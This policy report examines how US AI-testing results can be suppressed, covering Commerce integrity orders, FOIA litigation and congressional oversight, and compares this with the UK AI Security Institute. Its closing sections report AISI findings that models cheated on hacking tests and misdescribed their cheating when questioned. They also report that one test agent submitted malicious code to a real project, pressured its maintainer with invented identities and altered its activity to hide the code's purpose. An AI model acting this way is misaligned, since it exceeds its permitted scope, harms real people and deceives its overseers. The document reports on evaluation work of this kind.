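The Commerce Department adopted a department-wide integrity order on January 15, 2025, five days before Trump's inauguration, and his appointees paused it. The department's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025) objected that the order made the bureaus enforce "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" when hiring scientists and producing data, and promised a replacement by the end of the year. The replacement took effect on August 19, 2026, along with a second order on what the administration calls Gold Standard Science, according to the department's *Updates* (2026). The pause therefore lasted at least a year and was still in effect in June 2026, when the institute's public reports were reportedly halted.

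Under the new integrity order, the Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026), the Secretary chooses an integrity officer from the department's senior employees. The officer reports to the Deputy Secretary, a political appointee. If the Secretary chooses nobody, the Deputy Secretary does the job or picks someone else to do it. Complaints go through these steps:

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
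|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the complaint deserves an investigation | Integrity officer | 14 days |
| Investigate | Five employees picked by the officer: a senior chair, a lawyer and three experts | 120 days |
| Report, with a majority in agreement | The same five employees | 30 days |
| Make the final decision | Integrity officer | 7 days |

The steps add up to 171 days, not counting the time to assemble the committee. An AI developer can replace the model in question in that time. The experts give the process some independence because they need relevant credentials and at least one should come from another part of the department. But the officer picks them, can close a complaint before they meet, and has the final say on their report.

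These steps apply only to parts of the department that have no procedure of their own. NIST has one, so it would normally handle its own cases and send the department a confidential report on them twice a year. The department's officer must also check that NIST's rules don't conflict with the department's or with Trump's order. A stricter ban on suppression at NIST shouldn't count as a conflict, but the officer decides whether it does.

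Penalties range from a written warning to dismissal. If a complaint concerns someone who reports directly to the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary, the officer must refer it to the Inspector General. This requirement is the order's best safeguard against pressure from senior officials, and it could apply to the NIST director, who reports to the Secretary.

The order is much vaguer about what counts as a breach. It prohibits research misconduct, meaning fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and "violations of Scientific Integrity". It refers readers to a section that is supposed to explain these violations but only forbids them. A general definition elsewhere mentions honesty, objectivity and transparency. The order does not mention suppression, delay or a refusal to publish. Someone could argue that hiding a finished report is not transparent, but an officer who disagreed could dismiss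 the complaint within two weeks.

The department has had clearer language available for years. NOAA's *Scientific Integrity* (2022) defines interference to include "suppressing, altering, or otherwise impeding" the content or timely release of findings, unless a law, an executive order or a similar authority explicitly requires it. Under that wording, a complainant would not have to prove motive, and the official who blocked the release would have to cite the rule that required it.

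None of these policies covers the White House. The 2026 order applies to people "at the Department", so an employee could complain about a NIST manager who carried out a presidential adviser's instruction, but not about the adviser.

### "Gold Standard Science"

Trump's May 2025 order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, sets out nine principles for science: reproducibility, transparency, openness about error and uncertainty, collaboration, skepticism about its own assumptions, falsifiable hypotheses, unbiased peer review, acceptance of negative results, and freedom from conflicts of interest. The order also requires agencies to make "influential" scientific information public, including the models and analyses behind it, unless a law restricts disclosure.

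The administration argues that the public has lost confidence in science because of falsified data, irreproducible results, and politics under earlier presidents. Irreproducible results are a real problem, and the administration's remedies suit AI testing well. Scores changed without explanation between the institute's November and December 2024 reports, and a rule requiring testers to share their settings would have let readers find out why. Accepting negative results would also help, because a careful test showing that a model gives would-be attackers no advantage is as useful as one showing a danger, and much easier to leave unpublished.

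Commerce put the Deputy Secretary in charge of carrying out the order. NIST's part of the August 2025 plan is modest. The agency said it had long worked by similar principles and promised to add the order's nine principles to its directives and training, hold staff meetings and run surveys. It had recently streamlined how it clears papers for publication, and it planned to ask staff about the change after a year and check its publication records for "slow points". If NIST published those delays by subject, outsiders could see whether AI papers wait longer than other papers.

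The measures NIST chose for tracking its progress can miss unpublished research, though. One is the share of peer-reviewed publications that are free to read and come with full data. An agency that finished 20 papers and published two, both free to read and with full data, would score 100%.

FYI, the American Institute of Physics' policy news service, collected reactions to the agencies' plans. Ian Banks of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, welcomed the National Science Foundation's talk of cultural change because he believes scientific cultures resist the changes they need. Another commentator, Zaringhalam, thought the plans undercut the order's premise because the agencies were mostly describing what they already did. NIST's plan supports that reading.

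Critics of the order object mainly to who enforces its nine principles. Each agency head must assign a "senior appointee" to judge alleged violations, usually someone who owes the job to the president. The principles are broad enough for that person to find fault with almost any study. Outsiders cannot reproduce a test of an unreleased model on secret tasks, for example, so an appointee could block a report on that test but approve a report on a Chinese model tested on some of the same tasks.

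No public account describes Commerce using the order this way against an AI finding. The department's new procedure also puts scientists on the investigating committee, which answers part of the criticism, but an officer who reports to a political appointee can still overrule them. A career scientist with a fixed term could enforce the same nine principles without weakening the administration's case for reproducibility.

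### VCAT and the information-quality rules

The review of Dual_EC_DRBG by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT) shows what outside advisers can do when an agency's director wants their help. The committee praised NIST for promptly handing over documents and answering questions. Its meetings are open, and members of the public can comment on the record. NIST's 2024 order bars the agency from revising what its advisory committees write. But the NIST director appoints VCAT's members, and they can only make recommendations.

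At the end of the March 2026 briefing on the institute's work, NIST asked VCAT's members how to engage people outside the agency, which areas of AI NIST had left out, and how to speed up partnerships and recruit talented researchers. It did not ask how to decide which results to publish. The members could raise that question themselves, and a public meeting would be a good place to do so.

The information-quality rules come from a short provision that Congress passed in 2000. Agencies must ensure that the information they release is objective and useful, and anyone affected by a mistake can ask for a correction and appeal if the agency refuses. Important scientific documents also need peer review. An AI developer that thought the institute had tested its model badly could use these rules to demand that NIST defend or fix the score.

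However, they apply only to information that an agency releases. A company can file a formal complaint about a report that embarrasses it, but readers have no matching right to complain that a report was never published. This gives managers who want to avoid complaints another reason not to publish.

### The Arlington report under these rules

NIST's 2024 order was in force when officials held back the report on the Arlington red-teaming exercise. If WIRED's sources are right about the motive, this was political suppression as the order defines it. The order does not require a complainant to work at NIST, so one of the participants could have complained, but no public account mentions that anyone did.

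NIST could have answered a complaint by arguing that the report belonged to the participants and their organiser and was not a NIST finding. It could also have offered innocent explanations, such as giving the companies time to fix their products, which the order allows when a contract or a law requires it. The complainant would have had to show that the real motive was political, and the best evidence of that was in the memories and emails of the officials who made the decision.

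Even a successful complaint would not have guaranteed publication. The deciding official could have found a breach, recommended discipline and sent the report back for ordinary clearance, where the director could have stopped it again for another reason.

A complaint under the Commerce Department's 2026 order would be even weaker. The order treats omitting results as falsification only if the omission misrepresents the research record. NIST's published report on the ARIA pilot doesn't claim to cover the Arlington exercise, so leaving out the 139 attacks was not falsification. The complainant could rely only on the order's use of the word "transparency".

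Trump's own order may offer the better argument, because companies rely on AI 600-1 and the findings about its weak categories could well count as influential information that NIST has to publish. But under the long-standing federal definition, information is influential if the agency itself expects it to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions, so NIST would be judging the importance of a report it had already chosen not to release.

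The rules would therefore not have forced NIST to publish the report, in January 2025 or since. Under the 2024 order, a complainant could at most have won a ruling that NIST had held it back for a bad reason. NOAA's wording would have helped a little more, because NIST would have had to name the law or order that required the delay, and WIRED's sources did not mention one.

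## What Congress, courts and information requests can do

NIST's scientific integrity rules let the agency's leaders and the people who appoint them decide whether to publish. Congress, judges, auditors and members of the public can press those leaders, but so far they have obtained very little information about the US institute's unpublished work.

### Questions from Congress

According to the AP story carried by ABC News, Congress's questions about the halt came in August 2026, though Senator Budd had objected in June. His letter, in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), contains no questions and no deadline, so the White House could ignore it without refusing anything.

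The most direct questions came from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In an August 13 letter, he asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick for the "specific justifications" for three reported actions: blocking the institute's assessment reports, removing documentation about its testing agreements, and ousting Collin Burns and Chris Fall. Khanna asked for an answer by September 1 and does not appear to have published one. Lutnick could easily have disputed the claim that Fall was ousted, because Khanna also wrote in the letter that Fall had resigned.

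Khanna's letter was mostly about China. The administration's AI Action Plan directed the institute to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. The institute did so in 2025, but Khanna cited reports that its latest evaluations did not cover the talking points. He asked whether future ones would.

In early August, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand also asked the White House how it was assessing frontier models and restricting access to them, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). A letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), apparently the same one, went to six senior officials, including Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross, any of whom could assume that another would reply.

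The Commerce Department has a poor record of answering such letters. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST, wrote to Lutnick on October 16 that the department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests "in nearly two years". She set a new deadline of November 6 (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026).

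Lutnick can ignore these letters because nobody can enforce them. A committee can compel documents and testimony with a subpoena, but the majority party controls that power in the House, and Khanna and Lofgren are in the minority. Subpoenas can also take years to enforce, and developers can replace several generations of AI models in that time. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear his testimony until June 2021.

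Congress has more influence when the administration needs something from it. In July 2026 the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share information about software flaws. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) explains that these companies rely on a 2015 law that protects them from lawsuits. Congress had extended the law twice for short periods, and it was due to expire again on September 30. A senior official admitted that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Lawmakers could have demanded the rules for GOLD EAGLE, or the framework for testing models, in return for another extension.

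Congress could attach conditions to the institute's funding. A spending law could, for example, withhold part of the budget until NIST gave Congress a list of every completed evaluation and explained why any reports were unpublished. That would work faster than a lawsuit, but Congress would have to renew the condition every year and either get the president's signature or override a veto.

### What the Freedom of Information Act exempts

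Anyone can file a FOIA request without hiring a lawyer or giving a reason. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond, but large backlogs often make responses much slower. If the agency refuses or misses the deadline, the requester can sue. The agency then has to justify each refusal, and a judge can read the disputed documents in private.

FOIA gives access to existing records, but it can't make an official explain a decision or finish a report. It also doesn't cover the president's closest advisers, which could matter now that institute staff reportedly answer informally to a White House office. The science adviser's office and the national cyber director's office are subject to the law, according to Protect Democracy's complaint, but the chief of staff's office is not. A requester might still get NIST's copy of an email that the White House could keep secret.

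Four of the law's nine exemptions are especially relevant to AI testing.

| Exemption | What it protects | How it could apply to a test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified national security information | The secret hacking benchmark and its threshold |
| 3 | Information that another law keeps secret | Results of joint research under some federal contracts with companies |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government | Details of an unreleased model |
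| 5 | Internal advice, legal advice and other privileged communications | Drafts, reviewers' comments, and emails about whether to publish |

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers confidential commercial information that the government obtains from outside. The institute produces its own test scores, so they are harder to withhold than company documents such as a developer's description of its training data. Scores from tests done under a cooperative research agreement may be easier to withhold, because the confidentiality rules for those agreements can cover joint results.

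Exemption 5 is the most likely obstacle for someone investigating political interference. It protects internal deliberation so that officials can give frank advice before a decision, and therefore tends to cover an email in which one official urges another to delay a report. Factual findings usually get less protection than opinions, and a finished policy that an agency has started to apply gets less than a draft. A requester may therefore have a better chance of getting a suppressed report than of learning why officials suppressed it.

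### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy has tested these exemptions by requesting records about the White House's framework for reviewing frontier models. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), dated August 7, asks for the framework's complete text, among other records. The group sent similar requests to the national cyber director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold.

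The group also asked the agencies to speed up the request. The cyber director's office replied on August 17 that it needed more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The science office wanted the request delivered another way, and the other two did not respond within ten days, according to the complaint.

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) was reducing its backlog. It had 239 overdue requests in the second quarter of fiscal 2026, according to its *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026). A quarter later, it reported 144, after processing 110 requests and receiving 13 new ones. At that rate, it would have cleared the backlog in four or five months.

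Protect Democracy sued in the federal district court in Washington on September 1, arguing that the records could become "stale within weeks" because developers kept releasing models under rules the public couldn't see. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed with the suit, asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes effect before the case is decided. The group wanted proof of an adequate search by September 15 and all non-exempt records by September 30.

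Political pressure was growing at the same time. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right signed a letter urging the White House to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

By September 15 the science office had produced its 132 heavily redacted pages. According to Marcus, the few readable parts showed that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. That day the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework, the terms GOLD EAGLE had given to AI companies, documents identifying the "trusted partners" with early access to models, and the legal authority for both programmes. The Information describes an agreement between the two sides that month.

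The government refused to release anything more on October 30. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and its attached index, which cover 30 records and 60 pages and give the exemptions claimed for each:

- The framework itself, seven pages dated July 31 (Exemptions 1, 3 and 5).
- A draft executive order on AI security from May 24, also seven pages long (Exemption 5).
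- Twenty-eight messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 46 pages in all (Exemptions 1, 3 and 4).

The claim that Exemption 1 covers the framework is hard to reconcile with a White House official's earlier statement, in August, that it was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, which classification rules allow under certain conditions, or only some passages may be classified. If only some passages are classified, FOIA would normally require the government to release the rest, but the government said it could not separate out any parts to release.

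The case for withholding the framework under Exemption 5 also looks weak. The White House had described the document as complete and walked selected companies through it, so it was neither an obvious draft nor purely internal. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) notes that defenders of the secrecy had pointed to the document's "evolving nature", which could support the claim that it was a draft. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own FOIA request, told the outlet that the agencies involved "do not have executive privilege".

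For Exemption 3, the government relies on the same 2015 law that protects companies in GOLD EAGLE. That law keeps secret the information that companies share with the government about cyber threats and defences. It does not obviously cover a framework that officials wrote themselves, and Congress could settle whether it does the next time it extends the law.

The government has a better argument about the trusted partners. It says it drew their names from confidential customer lists, which companies ordinarily keep secret. A judge could still order it to release any part of the messages that reveals only the government's own decisions.

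The refusal came with an index of withheld documents, which shows that the framework is seven pages long and that messages about trusted partners went to AI companies between June 25 and September 17. The only record the government listed for its legal authority is a draft order, and it listed no terms for GOLD EAGLE. Such an index is useful for the same reason as a register of tests.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions a week after the refusal, and none appears to have followed by early December. The government took 12 weeks from the original request to refuse everything in the index, and a decision on the exemptions could take many more months. Courts can move faster when the dispute is only about delay. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Ordered to Fulfill DNC’s Records Inquiry* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a judge of the same court ordered three departments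 to finish their searches within five weeks and then produce 500 pages a month for each request. A similar order would not help here, because the government has already processed the 60 pages.

Even if the lawsuit succeeds completely, it would reveal the rules for testing but none of the institute's findings. Getting those would require a request to NIST, which is not a defendant. A requester could ask for a list of the institute's completed evaluations, or for reports that were ready when the halt began. Transformer reports that Fall's office seems to have tested a powerful Anthropic model days before the government forced it offline, so a requester could also ask for any record of that test.

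Anthropic might have obtained that record in court. On June 12, according to the complaint, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a directive that suspended public access to two of the company's models within 90 minutes. When a company challenges an agency's decision, the agency usually has to show the judge the evidence behind it. But the export-control law exempts most such decisions from ordinary court review, and the bureau lifted the restrictions on June 30.

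### Inspectors general, the GAO and whistleblowers

Inspectors general work inside departments, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits departments for Congress. Both can investigate without waiting for an agency to release anything. Whistleblower laws protect employees who reveal wrongdoing.

| Check | What starts it | What it can obtain | Typical time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
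| Commerce Department's Inspector General | A complaint, a request from Congress or the office's own decision | Department records and interviews with staff | Ten months in the Hurricane Dorian case | Cannot order publication, and the president can dismiss the Inspector General |
| GAO | A law or a request from Congress | Agency records, for which it can sue | Often a year or more | Can only recommend changes, and has less access to intelligence agencies |
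| Whistleblower protection | An employee who reports wrongdoing | A remedy for retaliation | Months to years | Does not cover leaks of classified information to the press |

Khanna's letter does not mention an investigation by either office. The GAO may be the best option for the minority party, because it gives requests from a committee's senior minority member the same priority as requests from the chair. Lofgren could ask it to count the institute's completed tests and compare them with the published reports. GAO auditors with security clearances could examine the reasons for withholding each unpublished result, then publish totals without revealing dangerous details.

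An inspector general is closer to the evidence but easier to remove. By law, the president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before dismissing one. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025 without doing so. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate the inspectors general who had sued.

Since 2012, federal law has protected employees, including scientists, who disclose efforts to suppress or distort technical information, if they reasonably believe the suppression breaks the law, amounts to gross mismanagement or seriously endangers the public. A tester who thought an official had suppressed an alarming result could take it to the Inspector General or to Congress. Going to a reporter would be riskier, because the test report might contain a developer's trade secrets, and it is a crime for a federal employee to disclose those without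 authority. The protection is also weaker in practice than on paper, since someone can lose their job and not win a retaliation case until years later.

### The House bill and three earlier episodes

On June 25, 2026, sixteen days after the reported halt, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the institute in law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation, authorise $20 million a year, twice its current budget, from fiscal 2027 to 2032, and cap the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire.

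The sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, considered $20 million "insufficient" for all the centre's responsibilities. He proposed $100 million a year and an end to the cap, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported more money but did not want the issue to hold up the bill. Even if Congress provided the full $20 million, the centre would have about a quarter of its British counterpart's budget.

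The committee approved other work for NIST on the same day, including research on tracing the origin of digital content, a subject missing from Lutnick's 2025 list of tasks for the institute. But politics in Congress also limits what NIST measures. Representative Luz Rivas, a Democrat, wanted to amend a bill on data centres so that NIST would study how their energy and water use affects nearby communities. She said the majority had threatened to withdraw the whole bill if she offered the amendment. Babin replied that he encouraged debate, but that nobody should assume the committee would adopt an idea just because a member proposed it.

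The bill does not appear to have become law. By November the institute had not received the name or money the bill would have given it. Roll Call mentions no Senate version, and any bill that has not passed both houses expires when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Bills to establish the institute expired the same way two years earlier, after committees in both houses had approved them. Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on a draft that would combine the institute's legal status with rules for frontier models and a ban on many state AI laws. That could win more votes for the institute or make its legal status depend on a much more contentious bill. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee vote on another AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, with new language on keeping models contained, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI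 containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

If Obernolte's bill passed, a Commerce Secretary could no longer abolish the institute by issuing a press release. But Roll Call's account of the bill mentions no duty to publish findings and no protection for the institute's head. Without such terms, the bill would not have prevented any of the three episodes that have raised the most doubt about the institute and NIST.

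If the bill applies only to the institute, it would not have covered the unpublished Arlington report, because another part of NIST ran that exercise. A publication rule would have to cover every AI test that NIST conducts, funds or organises, as well as reports by outside participants. It could require publication within 180 days of the end of testing. For Arlington, that deadline would have been April 24, 2025. Biden's officials could still have left the report to their successors, but Trump's appointees would then have had to publish it or visibly break the law.

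Legal status alone would not have stopped the June 2026 halt either, since the institute kept operating throughout. The law's wording also matters, because courts can order an agency to do something specific that a law says it "shall" do, but usually not something it "may" do. Adding "as appropriate" would weaken even a "shall". The AI Action Plan used that phrase about tests for Chinese propaganda, and the institute reportedly stopped publishing the results anyway.

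A stronger clause would require the institute to publish a summary of every completed evaluation of a released model, whatever the developer's nationality. It would need exceptions for classified details and trade secrets, or no developer would share an unreleased model. To keep officials from stretching those exceptions, the clause could require them to publish everything else and send Congress a written reason for each omission, signed by a named official. It should also bar anyone outside NIST from delaying a report except through the same written process. An administration could still classify an entire report, but Congress would at least know the report existed.

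A removal like Collin Burns's in April 2026 is the hardest of the three to prevent. Congress could give the institute's head a fixed term and allow dismissal only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the single heads of two agencies in 2020 and 2021. It has been more willing to accept limits on removing lower officials appointed by a department head, as the institute's head is, though a new case could change that.

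Even this might not have protected Burns, because the Commerce Department maintained that he had not finished joining. The protection would have to begin when the Secretary announces an appointment, with an exception for candidates who fail a security or ethics check. Congress could also require advance notice and reasons for a removal, as it does for inspectors general. The January 2025 dismissals suggest that the law would also need to specify a remedy, such as reinstatement or a bar on paying a replacement until the notice period ends.

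## How the United Kingdom and other countries arrange it

Congress has tried more than once to give the US institute a basis in law. UK AISI has never had one, yet it has published far more about American models than the US institute has.

Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, announced the British institute in November 2023. Critics argued that it could slow innovation or duplicate AI companies' own work, according to Eastern Eye. The Labour Party kept the institute after winning the general election in July 2024. In February 2025 Labour ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, rather than on bias or freedom of speech.

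The change narrowed the remit less than it might seem. Since then, UK AISI has posted studies of whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI systems persuade people, and how the phrasing of a question can make a model flatter the user. Judging by their titles, none of its posts from before or after the renaming is mainly about discrimination, so ministers may have ruled out a subject on which the institute had published little.

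### Inside a ministry that no longer exists

UK AISI describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No Act of Parliament sets out its duties, so ministers could redirect or close it without a vote. A prime minister can reorganise departments almost as freely. Andy Burnham, who succeeded his Labour colleague Keir Starmer in July 2026, abolished the institute's department on his first day in office.

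Burnham merged the ministry into an enlarged business department and removed the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, according to Enterprise Nation's *PM brings AI to cabinet as tech department merged with business*. He also invited the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to attend cabinet. The Institute for Government, a think tank, said the old ministry "made sense" because it had brought related policies together. At the end of November, the AI Security Institute's website still listed it as part of the abolished ministry. If it moves to the business department, the people overseeing it will also be responsible for promoting trade and industry, as the US Commerce Secretary is.

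The institute kept publishing despite the upheaval, listing 13 posts between July 21 and October 26, several of them unwelcome to American developers. The effect of the 2024 election is harder to judge, because the institute's blog has no posts between May 20 and August 23, 2024. British civil servants must avoid announcements that could influence an election campaign, which explains the gap until the vote on July 4 but not the seven weeks after it. By November the institute was publishing its unflattering results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The campaign rule restricts publication, but it begins and ends on known dates, so officials don't have to guess what the winners will dislike, as NIST's officials apparently did with the Arlington report.

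Some senior staff have served under both parties. Jade Leung became the institute's chief technology officer under Sunak, and Burnham's government made her vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Henry de Zoete, now one of the institute's two directors, had advised Sunak on AI. The institute has had a new director since December 2025 and has lost its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, apparently without a political dispute like the one over Collin Burns.

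The institute is well funded by the standards of such bodies. It gets about $80 million a year, according to an AP comparison with the American budget. Narayan (2026) said in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, that it had more than a hundred technical staff. It also funds outside research, and in February 2026 it announced 60 grants from a £27 million fund that it shares with partners.

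Its publication policy is loose. The institute promises on its blog to share "many" of its tools and findings, which doesn't commit it to publishing any particular one. The public learns more about some tests than others. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times profile, describes how testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. It also describes how they got another AI system to give instructions for making a lethal mixture at home, but the newspaper agreed not to name that system.

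UK AISI has less legal protection than its American counterpart, whose parent agency has statutory duties on AI. It has probably survived because both main parties wanted it. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) argues that the institute's privileged access to models helps with national security and economic growth and gives Britain influence abroad. No British government has yet taken office wanting to dismantle the institute or reverse its work, so the arrangement has not been tested.

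### Five models that cheated on hacking tests

In July 2026 UK AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat without being prompted to. Its paper *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is outside a task's scope or against the rules. As in the 2024 hacking challenges, the models had to find hidden text in a simulated system. They were allowed to attack that system but not, for example, to search the internet for the solution or break into the software running the test.

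Staff used another AI model to read each run and flag violations, and they checked this monitor against examples of cheating they had found by hand. The monitor can miss cases, so the institute treats its figures as minimums. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates as percentages of 475 runs per model, and the numbers of runs in the table are calculated from those percentages.

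| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 37 | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, each rate would have a standard error of roughly 1.4 percentage points, so the three OpenAI models are too close to rank. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is about three times its own standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But repeated runs of the same task tend to have similar results, which makes even that gap less certain than the standard error implies. The institute found no sign that more capable models cheat more or less often, and thinks that a developer's training methods matter more.

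Questioning the models afterwards didn't reliably expose the cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. The institute had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of that part of the analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning. Limited access can leave gaps even in a study the institute is free to publish.

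In one case, staff had accidentally given the model an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's systems, and set off a security alarm. The institute saw no damage but acknowledged that the attempt could have worked against a less secure system.

The results were awkward for testers as well as developers, because a model that finds the answer online can look like a better hacker than it is. UK AISI says it reads transcripts by hand before publishing scores and knows of no successful cheating in its published results, though its reviewers could have missed some. Other researchers could look for missed cases if they had the transcripts, but publishing them could also help attackers.

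### The August incident report

A week after the institute published the cheating study, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. They found that an AI agent had submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Staff ended all the related tests within an hour of the alarm. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published by August 4, named the models involved.

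The test compared two simulated computer networks, using seven models in 122 runs. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs also influenced one another, because an agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. These figures therefore don't show that Mythos 5 attacks outsiders in 21% of its runs.

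In the most serious case, the agent researched the maintainers of an open-source project, invented several identities and used them to pressure one of the maintainers to accept its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute could not tell when, or to what extent, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people and not a fictional test.

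The institute accepted part of the blame. Staff had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full capabilities. They had no system for monitoring the runs live. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. The institute also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risks of internet access as models improved.

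Anthropic responded mildly, calling for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely and saying it looked forward to working with the institute, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Some comment from elsewhere in the British government was sharper. Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, warned that detecting such incidents afterwards "will not be enough".

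The institute published within a week, which was quick, especially for a report that embarrassed both it and two companies it depends on. But keeping the incident secret would have been difficult, since the institute had to tell GitHub and the people its agents had contacted. It also planned an outside review by METR, the non-profit evaluator, and in October it published separate posts on its new security measures and on why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

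### The White House and British access

In September 2026, the US government intervened in UK AISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI, which AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls "voluntary collaborations".

On September 1, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners, without first giving it to the institute. The company did not publicly explain why, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Financial Times reported that British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

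On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg.

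The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This is a reasonable concern, similar to Anthropic's own reason for restricting Mythos in April. A senior official also told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The policy may have been newer than the official suggested, because Cavanaugh and Singer report that earlier in the year UK AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

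None of the reports supports the idea that the request was retaliation for the incident report, though it came less than two months later. The request came from the White House, not the companies, and it also covered OpenAI, whose model accounted for only two of the 19 actions.

On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) says neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the Telegraph's account that Narayan had privately lobbied for the reversal, and that it restored access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well. Neither government appears to have published the terms, so the White House could repeat the request when the next powerful model is ready.

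The dispute restricted the institute's agenda but apparently not its freedom to publish. On September 28, before the reported reversal, it released its unflattering results on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A tester with no early access can usually wait for a model's release and use it as a customer, but it then has to test with the developer's filters on, and any serious weakness has already reached the public. The institute could not do even this with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had limited the model to American organisations.

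UK AISI can therefore lose access to a model if the developer declines to share it or if the US government asks the developer not to. British ministers control neither decision, and a British law protecting the institute's staff and reports would not have prevented either.

### When the findings suit the government

The institute's warnings have been useful to Burnham, who wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on AI safety while Britain chairs it in 2027. On November 29, the institute's directors set out its concerns in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods and found no reliable proof that these methods would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

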